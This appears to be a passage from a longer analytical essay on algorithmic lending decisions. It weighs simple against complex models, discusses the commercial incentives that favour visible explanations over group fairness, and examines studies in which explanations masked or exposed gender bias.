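A simple rule, in the paper's sense, sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest. It rates everyone in a cell at the cell's average quality, and at least one cell mixes applicants of different quality. Short decision trees work like this, as do rules that drop some variables. The theorem states that for every such rule there is a more complicated one that is at least as efficient and equitable whatever share of applicants the institution accepts, and strictly better on both measures for some share.

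For example, suppose the lender has 100 male and 100 female applicants and can fund 40 loans. Applicants with a record of paying rent on time have a 90% chance of repaying, and the rest have a 60% chance. Sixty of the men and 40 of the women have a good rent record. A simple rule that ignores rent records puts all 200 applicants in one cell, with an average repayment chance of 75%, so the lender chooses among them at random.

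| What the lender uses | Women approved | Men approved | Loans repaid, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rent record nor gender | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Rent record and gender | 22 | 18 | 36 |
| Rent record only | 16 | 24 | 36 |
| Gender only | 0 | 40 | 31.2 |

Merging people with and without good rent records therefore leaves the lender with six fewer repaid loans and the women with two fewer approvals than the rule in the second row. It also hurts reliable women, who cannot show that they pay their rent.

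But the improvement depends on using gender. If the lender considers rent and ignores gender, it gets the same 36 repaid loans but approves only 16 women, fewer than under the simple rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that in their own example, too, the most accurate ranking accepts a smaller share of the disadvantaged group than a simple one does at some acceptance rates. US law doesn't allow lenders to consider gender in loan decisions, so the lender can't adopt the better rule. The theorem applies more directly to institutions that may take disadvantage into account, such as a college that considers where its applicants grew up.

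The last row of the table illustrates their second theorem. Once the lender ignores rent, gender helps it predict repayment, because men on average have a 78% chance of repaying and women 72%. A lender that cared only about repayment would then approve men first. If it knew everyone's rent record, gender would not improve its predictions, so simplifying the rule has given the lender a new reason to discriminate.

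Something like this may happen in hiring. Some parts of the US have barred employers from asking about criminal records early in the process. In a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite, racial gaps in callbacks grew after such laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see criminal records relied on race instead.

Both accuracy and equity can improve without using gender if women are behind on the facts the lender already considers but ahead on one that it ignores. If the numbers in the example were reversed, so that 60 women and 40 men had good rent records, a lender that looked at rent alone would approve 24 women and 16 men on average and still get 36 repaid loans. The theorem's assumption about disadvantage rules this case out, but the case may be more useful to a real lender, because the lender can add rent records without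 considering gender.

In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Agarwal proved a version of the theorem without this assumption. He measured unfairness by errors, weighting those that hurt the disadvantaged group at least as heavily as those that hurt the advantaged one. His improved rule still singles out disadvantaged applicants, so it has the same legal problem. He also noted that the framework does not cover linear models. A points table that adds up scores is a linear model, so neither theorem shows that the lender could improve on its table in this way.

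### What simple models offer in return

The theorem shows that a better rule than the simple one exists, but somebody has to find it. Supporters of simple models reply that unfairness is easier to find and fix in them. For example, anyone can see exactly which inputs Rudin's three-rule list for predicting rearrest uses. With a post-hoc explanation of a complicated model, a reader may not even be able to tell whether the model uses race. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that simple models may be easier to audit and that more people may be able to take part in designing them.

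This advantage is real but limited. Reading a rule shows which inputs it uses, but not whether they are proxies or how large a gap they produce between groups. The participants who missed the bias against women's colleges were looking at the weights of a simple model. An auditor with figures on each college's students could have found the bias, but she could also test a complicated model by changing one detail at a time, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. Simplicity helps an auditor most when she wants to know where a gap comes from and how to remove it.

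The theorem also gives no guide to the size of the loss. If the features that a simple rule ignores carry almost no information, a better rule exists but hardly matters. Fazelpour makes a related point about fairness and accuracy. Let L(h) be the prediction error of a model h, H the set of all models the lender could use, and F the subset that meets some fairness requirement. Then

min L(h) over F ≥ min L(h) over H,

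because searching a smaller set can't turn up a better model. But the two sides may be equal or nearly so, since many different models often predict about equally well. The same is true if F is the set of interpretable models. Whether a lender has to give anything up therefore depends on its data, and it would be a mistake to assume a cost before looking.

In tests, simple models were moderately less accurate than complex models held to the same fairness limit. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and Benson, 2022) presents a method for finding the most accurate decision tree that keeps the disparity between groups within a chosen limit. On widely used test datasets, these trees were about 4.2 percentage points less accurate on new cases than the best complex models under the same limit. For a lender with 2,000 applicants, that would mean about 84 more mistaken decisions.

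This loss was in accuracy, not fairness, because the limit on disparity was the same. A simple model can be as fair as a complex one by a given measure if the lender accepts more mistakes. A lender that won't accept them could keep the limit and use a complex model, or loosen the limit, which would make its decisions less fair. The trees stayed within the limit because Jo and colleagues built it into the search. If a lender chose a tree only because customers could understand it, the tree might not meet the limit.

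## The economics of investing in explanation or in fairness

If explanations don't make decisions fairer, a lender has to pay for fairness separately. Economic theory suggests that it will often spend too little, because firms put their effort into work that customers can see, and a lender's customers can't check how it treats different groups. This prediction is weaker when the customer is a bank buying scoring software, since a bank can check far more than an applicant can.

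### Qualities that buyers can't check

Economists sort products by when a buyer can judge them. People can inspect clothes before buying them, but can judge a wine only by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a third category, credence goods, which buyers may be unable to judge even afterwards. A car owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether all the parts the mechanic replaced needed replacing.

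*Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) explains the original argument that sellers tend to prescribe more than the customer needs, even when they face competition. The argument assumes that the seller knows more than the customer and that it is cheaper for one seller to both diagnose and fix the problem. In the paper's own model of two rival repair shops, there is no equilibrium without fraud (an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody could gain by changing only their own behaviour).

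Later economists also applied the term to how a product is made. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) mentions organic food, tuna caught without harming dolphins, and low-emission electricity. Group fairness is a credence attribute of this kind. A borrower could repay a loan for ten years without learning how often the lender approves women, but she sees an explanation as soon as she gets the decision.

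She can see that the lender gave an explanation, but she can't check whether it is true. The lender both makes the decision and writes the reasons for it, much as the mechanic both diagnoses the fault and repairs it. The explanation's accuracy is therefore another credence attribute.

### Why effort moves to visible work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who divide their effort among several tasks when their employer can measure only some of the results. Its first example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

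With one measured task and one unmeasured task, the best reward for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂.

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how quickly one task gets harder as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 10. If the tasks compete for the worker's time and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.6, the expression equals 4. If work on one task makes the other easier and the ratio is −0.3, it equals 13, so the employer should reward the measured task more than in the first case.

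The best bonus for measurable work can even be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom considered a building contractor whose client can measure whether the work is finished on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. If attention to detail is essential, and the contractor will give some of it without a bonus, the client should pay a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time.

The lender is like the contractor, and its customers are like the client. Customers can see explanations and reward the lender for them with trust and business, but they can't reward equal treatment in the same way. A client can use Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution and drop the bonus for speed, but thousands of separate applicants can't agree to reward explanations less.

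The problem is easier to solve inside the lender, because managers can calculate approval rates for men and women. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A lender could have one team write explanations and judge it by customer surveys, and give a separate team a fixed budget to work on fairness. This would help only if the lender's managers wanted fair decisions.

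### A model with invented numbers

A simple model shows how much visibility could matter. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real firm. A firm has one unit of effort to divide between explanation, e, and fairness, f. It chooses the split that maximises

a√e + k√f, where k = vb + dL.

Here a is the value of the trust that explanations earn, b is the value of fairness when customers can see it, and v is the chance that they see it. The chance that someone exposes unfairness is d, and the loss that exposure would cause is L. Work on fairness helps to avoid that loss. The square roots mean that each extra bit of effort achieves less than the one before.

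At the best split, the firm can't gain by moving a little effort from one task to the other. The two marginal gains must therefore be equal:

a / (2√e) = k / (2√f).

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives f/e = k²/a². Since e and f add up to one,

f = k² / (a² + k²).

In the table, a and b are both 10, so if customers could see fairness, they would value it as much as explanation. L is 50.

| Chance that customers see fairness (v) | Chance of exposure (d) | Value of fairness to the firm (k) | Share of effort for fairness |
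|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 2 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 6 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 6 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 10 | 50% |

In the first row, fairness is worth a fifth as much to the firm as explanation but gets only a twenty-fifth as much effort, because the effort ratio is the square of the value ratio. Making fairness more visible or exposure more likely raises fairness's share of effort to about a quarter, and doing both raises it to half.

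Survey results differ on whether people give fairness less weight (b) than explanation (a). In the survey of American job seekers, a bias audit had about 0.53 times the weight of an explanation, while in the German tax survey fairness had about 1.16 times the weight of explainability. With these ratios, the share would be 2% or 4% in the first row and 37% or 54% in the last. Customers' preferences therefore have little effect on the firm's choice when fairness is hidden, and much more when customers can see it.

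The model's most important omission is that work on one task may help with the other. Staff who prepare explanations might notice that an input is a proxy for gender. Suppose a tenth of the effort spent on explanation also counts as work on fairness, so the firm maximises a√e + k√(f + 0.1e). With the values in the first row, the firm would then put all its effort into explanation, but would still do the equivalent of 0.10 units of fairness work, compared with 0.04 without this overlap. A firm without a fairness budget might therefore make fairer decisions than one with a small budget. But explanations could also make decisions less fair. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, they led people to approve fewer women, so a firm might have to spend some of its fairness effort repairing that damage.

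The model also assumes that the firm has a fixed amount of effort to divide between explanations and fairness. If the firm could buy as much effort as it wanted at a constant price, it would still divide its spending in the same ratio, but spending more on explanations would not reduce its spending on fairness. The model does not include legal duties to explain decisions.

### Competing with explanations

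The value of an explanation to a firm also depends on what its competitors offer. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, modelled a market with two firms, using loans as their main example. A customer who chooses one of the firms gets a benefit of

V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − m|.

V is the product's base value to the customer, q is its quality, θ is how much this customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is the customer's loss from an explanation that doesn't suit them, and a larger t increases this loss. Kinds of explanation lie along a line from 0 to 1, with the firm's kind at m and the kind that would suit this customer best at x. The level of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 for none to 1 for a full explanation, which suits everyone.

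Explanations therefore raise demand by reducing the cost of a poor fit. But they also make the two firms more alike, so the firms have to compete harder on price. Suppose t is 10 and the firms are at opposite ends of the line. When both have an explanation level of 0.2, a customer whose needs exactly match the first firm's explanations would pay up to 8 more to buy from it. At a level of 0.8 she would pay only 2 more, and at full explanation nothing more.

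This gives firms a reason to hold back, even though Mohammadi and colleagues assumed that explanations cost nothing to provide. Without regulation, if the firms use different methods and customers differ mainly in the explanations they need, both firms choose a level of

ξ = 1 − 1/(36βt),

where β sets how expensive quality is. If βt is 0.25, they provide 89% of a full explanation. If customers differ mainly in how much they care about quality, explanations don't change the firms' profits at all. The claim that firms invest where they gain trust therefore needs a qualification: explanations bring in less money when every competitor offers them too.

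Mohammadi and colleagues argued that requiring full explanation could harm customers, even though lower prices ought to benefit them. The rule could push profits below zero, so that both firms leave the market and customers lose the product. In other cases, no stable combination of prices and qualities exists. They concluded that a regulator can't successfully require full explanation when βt is above 4/9.

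That limit is hard to reconcile with Mohammadi and colleagues' own equation. At full explanation, the last term is zero for both firms whatever the value of t, so t should no longer affect anyone's choices. The firms could also still differ in quality, and Mohammadi and colleagues calculated that both firms profit when their quality differs. The finding that similar explanations intensify price competition is more convincing than the prediction that the market would collapse.

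*Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, the version published in *Marketing Science* in 2025, models a regulator who tries to maximise the benefit to consumers rather than total welfare. It again finds that full explanation can leave both firms and consumers worse off, and that flexible rules do better than either requiring full explanation or not regulating at all.

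The 2022 model also includes "XAI fairness", which is different from group fairness. Vertical XAI fairness means that customers who need the same kind of explanation get the same amount of it, however much they care about quality. This requires both firms to provide the same amount of explanation. Horizontal XAI fairness means that every customer's explanation suits them equally well, which requires full explanations from both firms. Neither measure concerns who gets a loan, so a regulator could achieve both even if each lender approved 60% of men and 45% of women.

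The model also fits loans awkwardly because Mohammadi and colleagues assumed that every customer buys from one of the two firms. A refused applicant buys nothing, yet has the greatest need for an explanation. The model may be a better fit for an approved borrower who wants to know why her interest rate is high.

### When reputation rewards fairness

A firm that depends on repeat customers has more to lose from treating them badly. This incentive works well for wine, because someone who dislikes a bottle can buy another brand next time. It is weaker for credence goods, whose quality buyers often can't judge even after using them. Dulleck and colleagues tested how much weaker in an experiment with 936 people.

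In one experiment, participants played buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. Each buyer needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment but did not know which. The seller knew, and could supply the cheap one while charging for the expensive one. Without safeguards, 53% of the buyers who needed the expensive treatment got the cheap one, which did not solve their problem, and the market produced only 18% of the possible gains from trade. When buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, the share of these buyers who got the cheap treatment was 56% and the gains from trade were 27% of the maximum, neither significantly different. When buyers could also choose among several sellers, the figures were 64% and 14%. Requiring sellers to solve the buyer's problem raised the gains from trade to 84% of the maximum.

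Reputation did reduce overcharging. When buyers needed only the cheap treatment, the share of sellers who provided it but charged for the expensive one fell from 88% to 62%. In the market without safeguards, about a quarter of sellers provided the right treatment in every round, although they could have earned more by cheating.

Reputation should do even less for group fairness, because these buyers at least found out whether their own problem had been solved. In the markets without the rule and without reputation, 57% of buyers traded again in the round after a successful treatment, compared with 32% after a failed one. An applicant who returns to the same lender ten times still sees only her own results, so she can't react to a gap between groups.

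To affect a lender's reputation, someone who can see many decisions has to expose the gap. A second illustrative calculation shows when this threat is strong enough. Let π be the lender's annual profit and c the amount it saves each year by neglecting fairness. Each year there is a chance d that someone exposes the gap. From the following year, the lender would permanently lose a share λ of its profit, and it would treat groups fairly from then on. If a dollar next year is worth δ dollars today, neglecting fairness doesn't pay as long as

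c ≤ δ × d × λ × π / (1 − δ).

Draws and colleagues found that 13% of the people who saw a gap between men and women decided against using an imaginary banking app. If exposure would cost the lender the same share of its profit, with δ at 0.9 and a 2% yearly chance of exposure (d = 0.02), the lender would maintain fairness only if doing so cost no more than 2.3% of its annual profit. With a 10% yearly chance of exposure, the limit would rise to about 12%. If the lender cared much less about future business and δ were 0.5, the limit would be only 1.3%, even with the 10% chance.

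This calculation and the effort model both assume that only unfair lenders get into trouble, but the Apple Card case suggests otherwise. If a lender that treats groups fairly still has a 1% chance each year of a damaging accusation, being fair reduces its risk only from 2% to 1%, and the amount worth spending on fairness falls by about half. Explanations might also protect the lender against such accusations, which would give it another reason to spend money on explanations.

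Outside information can make fairness more profitable. In *Saints and Markets*, Feddersen and Gilligan (2001) analysed a market in which an activist informs consumers about a credence attribute, which buyers never observe themselves, and found that firms could then compete on it. A campaign group that tested lenders and published credible results could have the same effect, by raising both v and d in the effort model. Fairness is most profitable through reputation when such a group exists, customers believe it, and the firm has a lot of future business to lose.

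### When the customer is a bank or an employer

Many software companies that build decision systems sell them to other organizations, for example a credit model to a bank or a screening tool to an employer. The applicants these systems evaluate have no part in the purchase, so their trust matters to the software company only if it matters to the buyer.

Group fairness is hardly a credence attribute for such a buyer. Detecting the lender's 15-point gap takes about 170 decisions from each group, and a bank with 1,000 applicants in each group has more than enough, provided it knows or can estimate each applicant's gender. It can also test the software before buying it. In the effort model, v might be 0.9. If the bank valued fairness at 10, as the customers did, k would be 10 and the software company would devote half its effort to fairness. If the bank valued it at only 2, the company would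 devote 7% of its effort to fairness.

A low share would then have a different cause, because a bank may know whether its decisions are fair and not care, while an applicant may care but be unable to tell. Telling the bank its own approval rates would not make it care. The remedy would have to give it a reason to, such as pressure from its customers or the risk of legal penalties.

Whether the bank gains from fixing unfairness also depends on the type of unfairness. If the software wrongly refuses women who would have repaid, the bank loses profitable loans, so it has a commercial reason to fix the problem. But it may not notice these errors, because refused applicants leave no repayment record. If the gap in approvals between men and women reflects real differences in repayment, closing it may cost the bank money.

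Buyers of decision software can want explanations for reasons that have little to do with trust. A US lender needs reasons for its refusal notices, so it may reject software that can't provide them. Loan officers may also want to know why the software recommends a refusal before they sign the refusal. The software company would then invest in explanations even if they didn't make any applicant trust the lender more.

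Buyers sometimes care about people outside the transaction. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling and Weber (2013) set up a laboratory market in which avoiding harm to third parties made production more expensive, and found a robust and persistent preference for avoiding the harm. This is encouraging for applicants, who are third parties when a bank buys software. But a bank's purchasing department has to justify its spending to others in the bank, and may be less willing than a participant in an experiment to pay extra to protect strangers.

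### Favouring interpretability so that people use the system

A firm might have a better reason than sales for putting interpretability first. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) pointed out in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that an accurate system helps no patients if clinicians refuse to use it. They argued that clinicians' preference for systems they can understand may be widespread enough to justify designing for it, even if it is a prejudice.

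Suppose an opaque system would improve treatment for 10 in every 100 patients, but only 40% of clinicians would use it. An interpretable system would improve treatment for 7 in 100, and 80% of clinicians would use it. If clinicians treat similar numbers of patients, the opaque system would help 4 in every 100 patients, while the interpretable system would help 5.6, even though it is less accurate.

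Hatherley and colleagues also thought that clinicians could be right to prefer systems they understand. An accurate diagnosis improves a patient's health only if the doctor interprets it properly and acts on it. They cited a study by Cai and colleagues in which some pathologists wanted software only for pointing out suspicious areas of an image. It did not need to be very accurate, because the pathologists would examine those areas themselves.

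The philosopher Alex John London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because less accurate models can lead to deaths. He observed that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledged that a citizen jury was less inclined to favor interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other settings. Patients may therefore disagree with clinicians, who decide whether to use a system but don't bear the consequences of its mistakes.

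A lender could make a similar argument about loan officers, but it would first need evidence that interpretability makes officers more likely to use the model. At the fashion company that DeStefano and colleagues studied, uncertain employees relied more on the opaque model. The argument is also stronger for interpretable models than for post-hoc explanations. Hatherley and colleagues objected that post-hoc explanations often leave out so much that a doctor who disagrees with the result has little reason to accept it.

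Most importantly, the argument weighs interpretability against accuracy, not against fairness. Wider use of a useful but slightly less accurate system spreads its benefits, but if the system approves women three-quarters as often as men, wider use also spreads that gap to more lenders. This could still be an improvement where loan officers treated women even worse, so the lender would have to compare the system's approval rates with those of the officers whose decisions it replaces.

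## How commercial incentives shape which explanations people see

A lender chooses which explanations to give applicants, and it may gain more from those that reassure them than from those that expose a problem. In an experiment on loan refusals, the explanation that drew the fewest complaints did not mention gender, even when the refusal was sexist. In another, people acting as loan officers were less willing to learn how an AI had made its predictions when they stood to profit from those predictions. Neither experiment is conclusive, but both suggest that a firm can have good reason to invest in explanations, though little reason to provide ones that would help anyone detect unfair treatment.

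### Choosing the explanation that draws the fewest complaints

A company can choose an explanation by testing several versions on users and keeping the one they respond to best. John-Mathews (2021), in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, argued that this method tends to select explanations that hide unethical decisions. An unethical decision ought to provoke objections, but a company that tests for fewer objections will treat them as a fault in the explanation. John-Mathews introduced the term "denunciatory power" for how far an explanation leads people to object when a decision is unethical. On this account, companies would select explanations with little denunciatory power even if nobody there wanted to hide anything.

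To test the idea, John-Mathews surveyed 800 people from a consumer panel in June 2020. Each imagined applying to a bank for a €1,500 loan over 26 months and having an algorithm refuse it. The applicant's details came from a real woman in a German credit dataset. The algorithm refused her but would have accepted her if she had been a man. For half the participants, the algorithm used gender, and the list of facts it considered included "Gender: Female". For the other half, the algorithm did not use gender, and the list left it out.

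Each half had four groups of 100 people. The first got no explanation. The second got a points table, which in the sexist version gave men 39 points and women 37. The third saw a chart of Shapley values, and the fourth read two counterfactuals, one about the size of the loan and one about its length. Participants could then comment freely on the decision. Nobody wrote anything positive, so the useful figure is the share who wrote something critical.

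| Explanation | Critical comments, sexist decision | Critical comments, decision without gender | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Points table | 51% | 35% | 0.02 |
| Shapley chart | 55% | 44% | 0.1 |
| Counterfactuals | 38% | 39% | 0.9 |

When the decision was sexist, counterfactuals cut critical comments from 55% to 38% compared with no explanation (p = 0.016). Participants who read counterfactuals reacted in almost the same way whether or not the decision was sexist. The Shapley chart exposed the sexism most clearly. People who saw it rated both fairness and trust lower when the decision was sexist than when it was not (3.3 against 3.7 in each case, p = 0.007 and 0.005). John-Mathews concluded that a company that wants fewer complaints would choose counterfactuals, the explanation least likely to expose the sexism.

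The statistical support for this is thin. Counterfactuals did not significantly raise trust (3.7 against 3.38, p = 0.1), and they left perceived fairness almost unchanged (3.45 against 3.48). The study compared three explanations with no explanation on four measures, and only one of the 12 tests gave a significant result (p = 0.016). If no explanation had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 18%. None of the results meets the threshold of about 0.004 that a standard correction for 12 tests would require. These figures come from the 2021 preprint, and the abstract of the journal version (John-Mathews, 2022, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*) draws the same conclusion.

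The preprint also reports that counterfactuals lowered the "claim rate", based on people's wish to contest the decision, from 58% to 37%, with a p-value of 0.1. The published p-values make more sense if these figures are average scores of 0.58 and 0.37 on the survey's scale from −2 to 2. If they were shares of 100 people, the p-value would be about 0.002. If they are average scores, the drop is small and does not mean that the share of people who wanted to contest the refusal fell by 21 percentage points.

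John-Mathews did not test whether counterfactuals had less denunciatory power than the other explanations. Sexism raised critical comments by 16 points with the points table and lowered them by one point with counterfactuals. The 17-point gap has a standard error of about 10, giving a p-value of about 0.08.

Even the 16 points may have little to do with sexism. In the sexist version of the points table printed in the preprint, the applicant's points add up to 243, above the pass mark of 210, but the text underneath gives her score as 201 and refuses her. In the version without gender, the points do add up to 201. If participants saw the same figures, anyone who checked the sum in the sexist version had good reason to complain about the arithmetic. The two points that women lost would not have changed the result with either total.

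### What the counterfactuals left out

John-Mathews restricted the counterfactuals to facts that an applicant could change, so neither could mention gender. Participants in both halves read the same two sentences, and only the list of facts at the start told them whether the algorithm used gender, so it is unsurprising that their reactions hardly differed. One of the sentences strangely told someone who had asked for €1,500 that the bank would have accepted a request for €3,000 to €4,000, but people who read it still complained less than people who got no explanation.

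Counterfactuals can expose discrimination if they include facts that people can't change. In the experiment by Dodge and colleagues, a counterfactual showed that a different race would have changed the prediction, and participants noticed. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023) suggests that counterfactuals could have revealed the bias against women in a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped, if they had repeatedly included gender or words associated with women.

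Telling a woman that she would have got a loan as a man would help her contest the refusal, but a lender has a respectable reason to leave this out, because it doesn't help her with her next application. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023) argues that explanations are valuable to the people affected by a decision to the extent that they provide evidence that the decision was unfair. By that standard, advice that applicants can act on may be the least valuable part of an explanation, although it is the part that a lender can give at the least risk to itself.

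The incentive to choose counterfactuals also depends on whether the lender uses gender in its decisions. When the decision did not involve gender, the points table drew slightly fewer critical comments than the counterfactuals did, 35% against 39%, though this difference could easily be due to chance. A lender that never used gender would thus have no clear reason to prefer counterfactuals. The lender in the running example uses time in the job, which is a proxy for gender. John-Mathews acknowledged that none of the three explanations detects unequal treatment when gender is not an input, so this lender could pick any of them without exposing its gap.

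Companies may test explanations for customer preference rather than for complaints. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) found that people showed no significant preference among three formats when a loan was refused, but preferred rankings of importance to counterfactuals when it was approved. A lender that chose the format its customers liked best might therefore not use counterfactuals.

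Testing which explanations people prefer has its own bias. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants favoured explanations that fitted what they already believed, such as that lenders care about income and employment. Some disliked explanations that mentioned gender, age or marriage because they considered these irrelevant to the decision. Only five people said this in the loan scenario, compared with 15 and 12 in two recommendation scenarios. Still, a company that dropped the explanations these users disliked would stop mentioning gender even where gender had affected the result.

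John-Mathews suggested that developers could correct for this by adding denunciatory power to their tests. They would simulate an unethical decision, compare people's reactions with and without it, and keep explanations that led people to object. The test would have to include many kinds of people, because they may not all notice the same problems. With the points table and the Shapley chart combined, sexism raised critical comments from 34% to 49% among women and from 46% to 56% among men. It raised them from 46% to 62% among people with higher education and from 31% to 40% among the rest. John-Mathews took this as evidence that women and more educated people object more readily to sexist decisions, but the increases differed by only five points between women and men and seven between the education groups, which could be due to chance in groups of this size.

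The proposal is technically simple, and a company that wanted to find its own mistakes could adopt it right away. But if the company only wanted to reduce complaints, it would be paying for a test that selects explanations likely to increase complaints.

### Choosing not to see an explanation

Explanations can also fail to expose bias because the people inside a firm don't look at them. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. An AI had rated one of two borrowers low risk and the other high risk. Participants could follow the AI and favour the low-risk borrower, or treat both alike.

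According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid. The second group had the same interest as the lender. Before deciding, participants could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and whether to see an explanation of it. Chan's (2025) registered plan for this experiment, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, called for 2,500 participants, half with each type of bonus.

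Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that in one study, roughly 80% of participants wanted the AI's prediction and 45% wanted the explanation for it. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The difference in avoidance was about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness.

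Participants seem to have avoided explanations because they didn't want to learn that the AI had marked someone down for race or gender and that they would earn more by going along with it. Those who wanted to earn a bonus might also have skipped explanations that didn't help them predict repayment, but Chan's design makes it less likely that this was the only reason. In one version, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even. An explanation involving phone numbers should be at least as useless for predicting repayment, but the difference between the two bonus groups almost vanished. The difference also shrank when Chan described the explanation as purely financial.

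Participants had some reason to expect that discovering bias would affect their decisions. When an explanation showed that race and gender had contributed to the high-risk rating, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally. Altiorem gives this as an increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Explanations therefore led some people to overrule a biased recommendation, although roughly three-quarters still did not.

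The avoidance effect is modest. More than half of participants skipped the explanation, and the bonus accounts for a difference of only about 9 or 10 points between the groups. The stakes were also tiny, and the online participants didn't have to justify their decisions to a manager. A professional loan officer might be more tempted to skip the explanation because more of her income is at stake, or less tempted because she could lose her job for ignoring discrimination.

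When other participants learned that someone had accepted biased recommendations for their own gain, they could reduce that person's bonus, and on average they took away 13.3% of the person's earnings. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender affected the rating. Deliberate ignorance therefore offered little protection against outsiders who knew about it, but a lender's customers rarely know which reports its managers declined to read.

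### What avoidance means for the business case

Chan's results complicate the claim that firms invest in explanations to earn trust. The Harvard Business School AI Institute cites a figure that 85% of businesses consider transparency critical to winning consumers' trust. A business could sincerely believe this and send every customer an explanation, while its own staff avoided explanations that would show them a problem. The profit motive would then favour explanations that reassure people over those that reveal problems. In the effort model, the value of explanation would be high for a letter that satisfies applicants and much lower, perhaps even negative, for a report that forces the firm to choose between fairness and profit.

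Firms may also buy too few explanations when they have nothing to hide. In a second experiment, Chan removed the conflict with fairness and asked participants to predict whether a borrower had repaid. The AI had rated the borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation showing whether the gap was the reason.

They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. The amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%, although this information should have made it more valuable. If the explanation showed that the gap had caused the high-risk rating, participants would now know that the AI had probably misjudged the borrower. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through this reasoning. Managers who make the same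 mistake would undervalue explanations that could keep them from refusing good customers, and firms could correct it with little more than some training.

### Selling space beside explanations

Greene and colleagues observed that explanations for consumers were still rare in 2023, despite much research, and suggested that firms had not found a way to make money from them. This counts against the argument that explanations pay for themselves by building trust, because if they did, firms would not need another source of income to provide them.

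Greene and colleagues proposed an "explanation platform" on which advertisers bid in an instant auction to place an advertisement beside someone's explanation. In one of their examples, a job applicant learns that she would have got an interview if her CV had included the programming language Python. A company that teaches Python would presumably pay well to reach her at that moment. The researchers expected the idea to work in lending and education as well as hiring, and thought the advertising income might encourage companies to offer explanations to people who would otherwise get none.

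They also called the idea a double-edged sword, because the revenue could influence which explanation a person sees. Suppose a company that sells evening courses pays the lender 2 dollars per letter to advertise beside explanations about raising the refused woman's income to 46,000 dollars, while nobody pays to advertise beside explanations about staying in the same job for four more years. Over 10,000 refusals, the lender could earn 20,000 dollars by always choosing the income explanation. Every letter would be accurate, but the lender would have chosen its explanation based on advertising revenue.

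The lender could go further with what Greene and colleagues called a spam explanation, which adds unnecessary features to make the explanation more valuable to advertisers. It might tell the woman that she would have got the loan with an income of 46,000 dollars and a certificate in personal finance. This is technically true, because the higher income alone would have been enough. A proper counterfactual names only changes needed to reverse the decision. Greene and colleagues also warned of perverse incentives. For instance, a lender that earned money from advertisements beside its refusal letters would have a small reason to refuse more people.

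This remains a proposal, and it is hard to say how much advertising would bring in. It matters to the wider argument because the same decision often has several true explanations. If the lender shows only one, chosen for its own benefit, the applicant loses the choice that Wachter and colleagues wanted her to have.

### Making an unfair model look fair

A firm could also choose explanations to conceal discrimination. John-Mathews cites a 2019 warning by Aïvodji and colleagues about fairwashing, which means using an explanation to make an unfair system look fair. Post-hoc explanations that rely on an imitation of the real model can be used this way, because several imitations may fit the model about equally well and the firm chooses which to publish.

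An imitation of the lender's model can hide a gap in approval rates with only a few inaccuracies. If it matched all 2,000 decisions except that it also approved 30 of the refused women, it would agree with the real model on 98.5% of applicants and just reach the four-fifths benchmark. If it approved 150 of them instead, it would show no gap and still agree on 92.5%. The lender might not be able to find a simple model that differs from the real one in just these cases, but a high rate of agreement does not prove that an imitation accurately reflects the real model's group fairness.

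The lender picks the reference applicant for its Shapley values, so it can influence the explanation even when the calculation is exact. If it picks the applicant with an income of 52,000 dollars and one year in the job, the refused woman scores 70 points less than that applicant, and all 70 come from income. Her short time in the job, the proxy that may be causing the gap between women and men, gets no points. A lender could keep this proxy out of its letters by comparing each refused applicant with an approved one who had spent the same time in their job.

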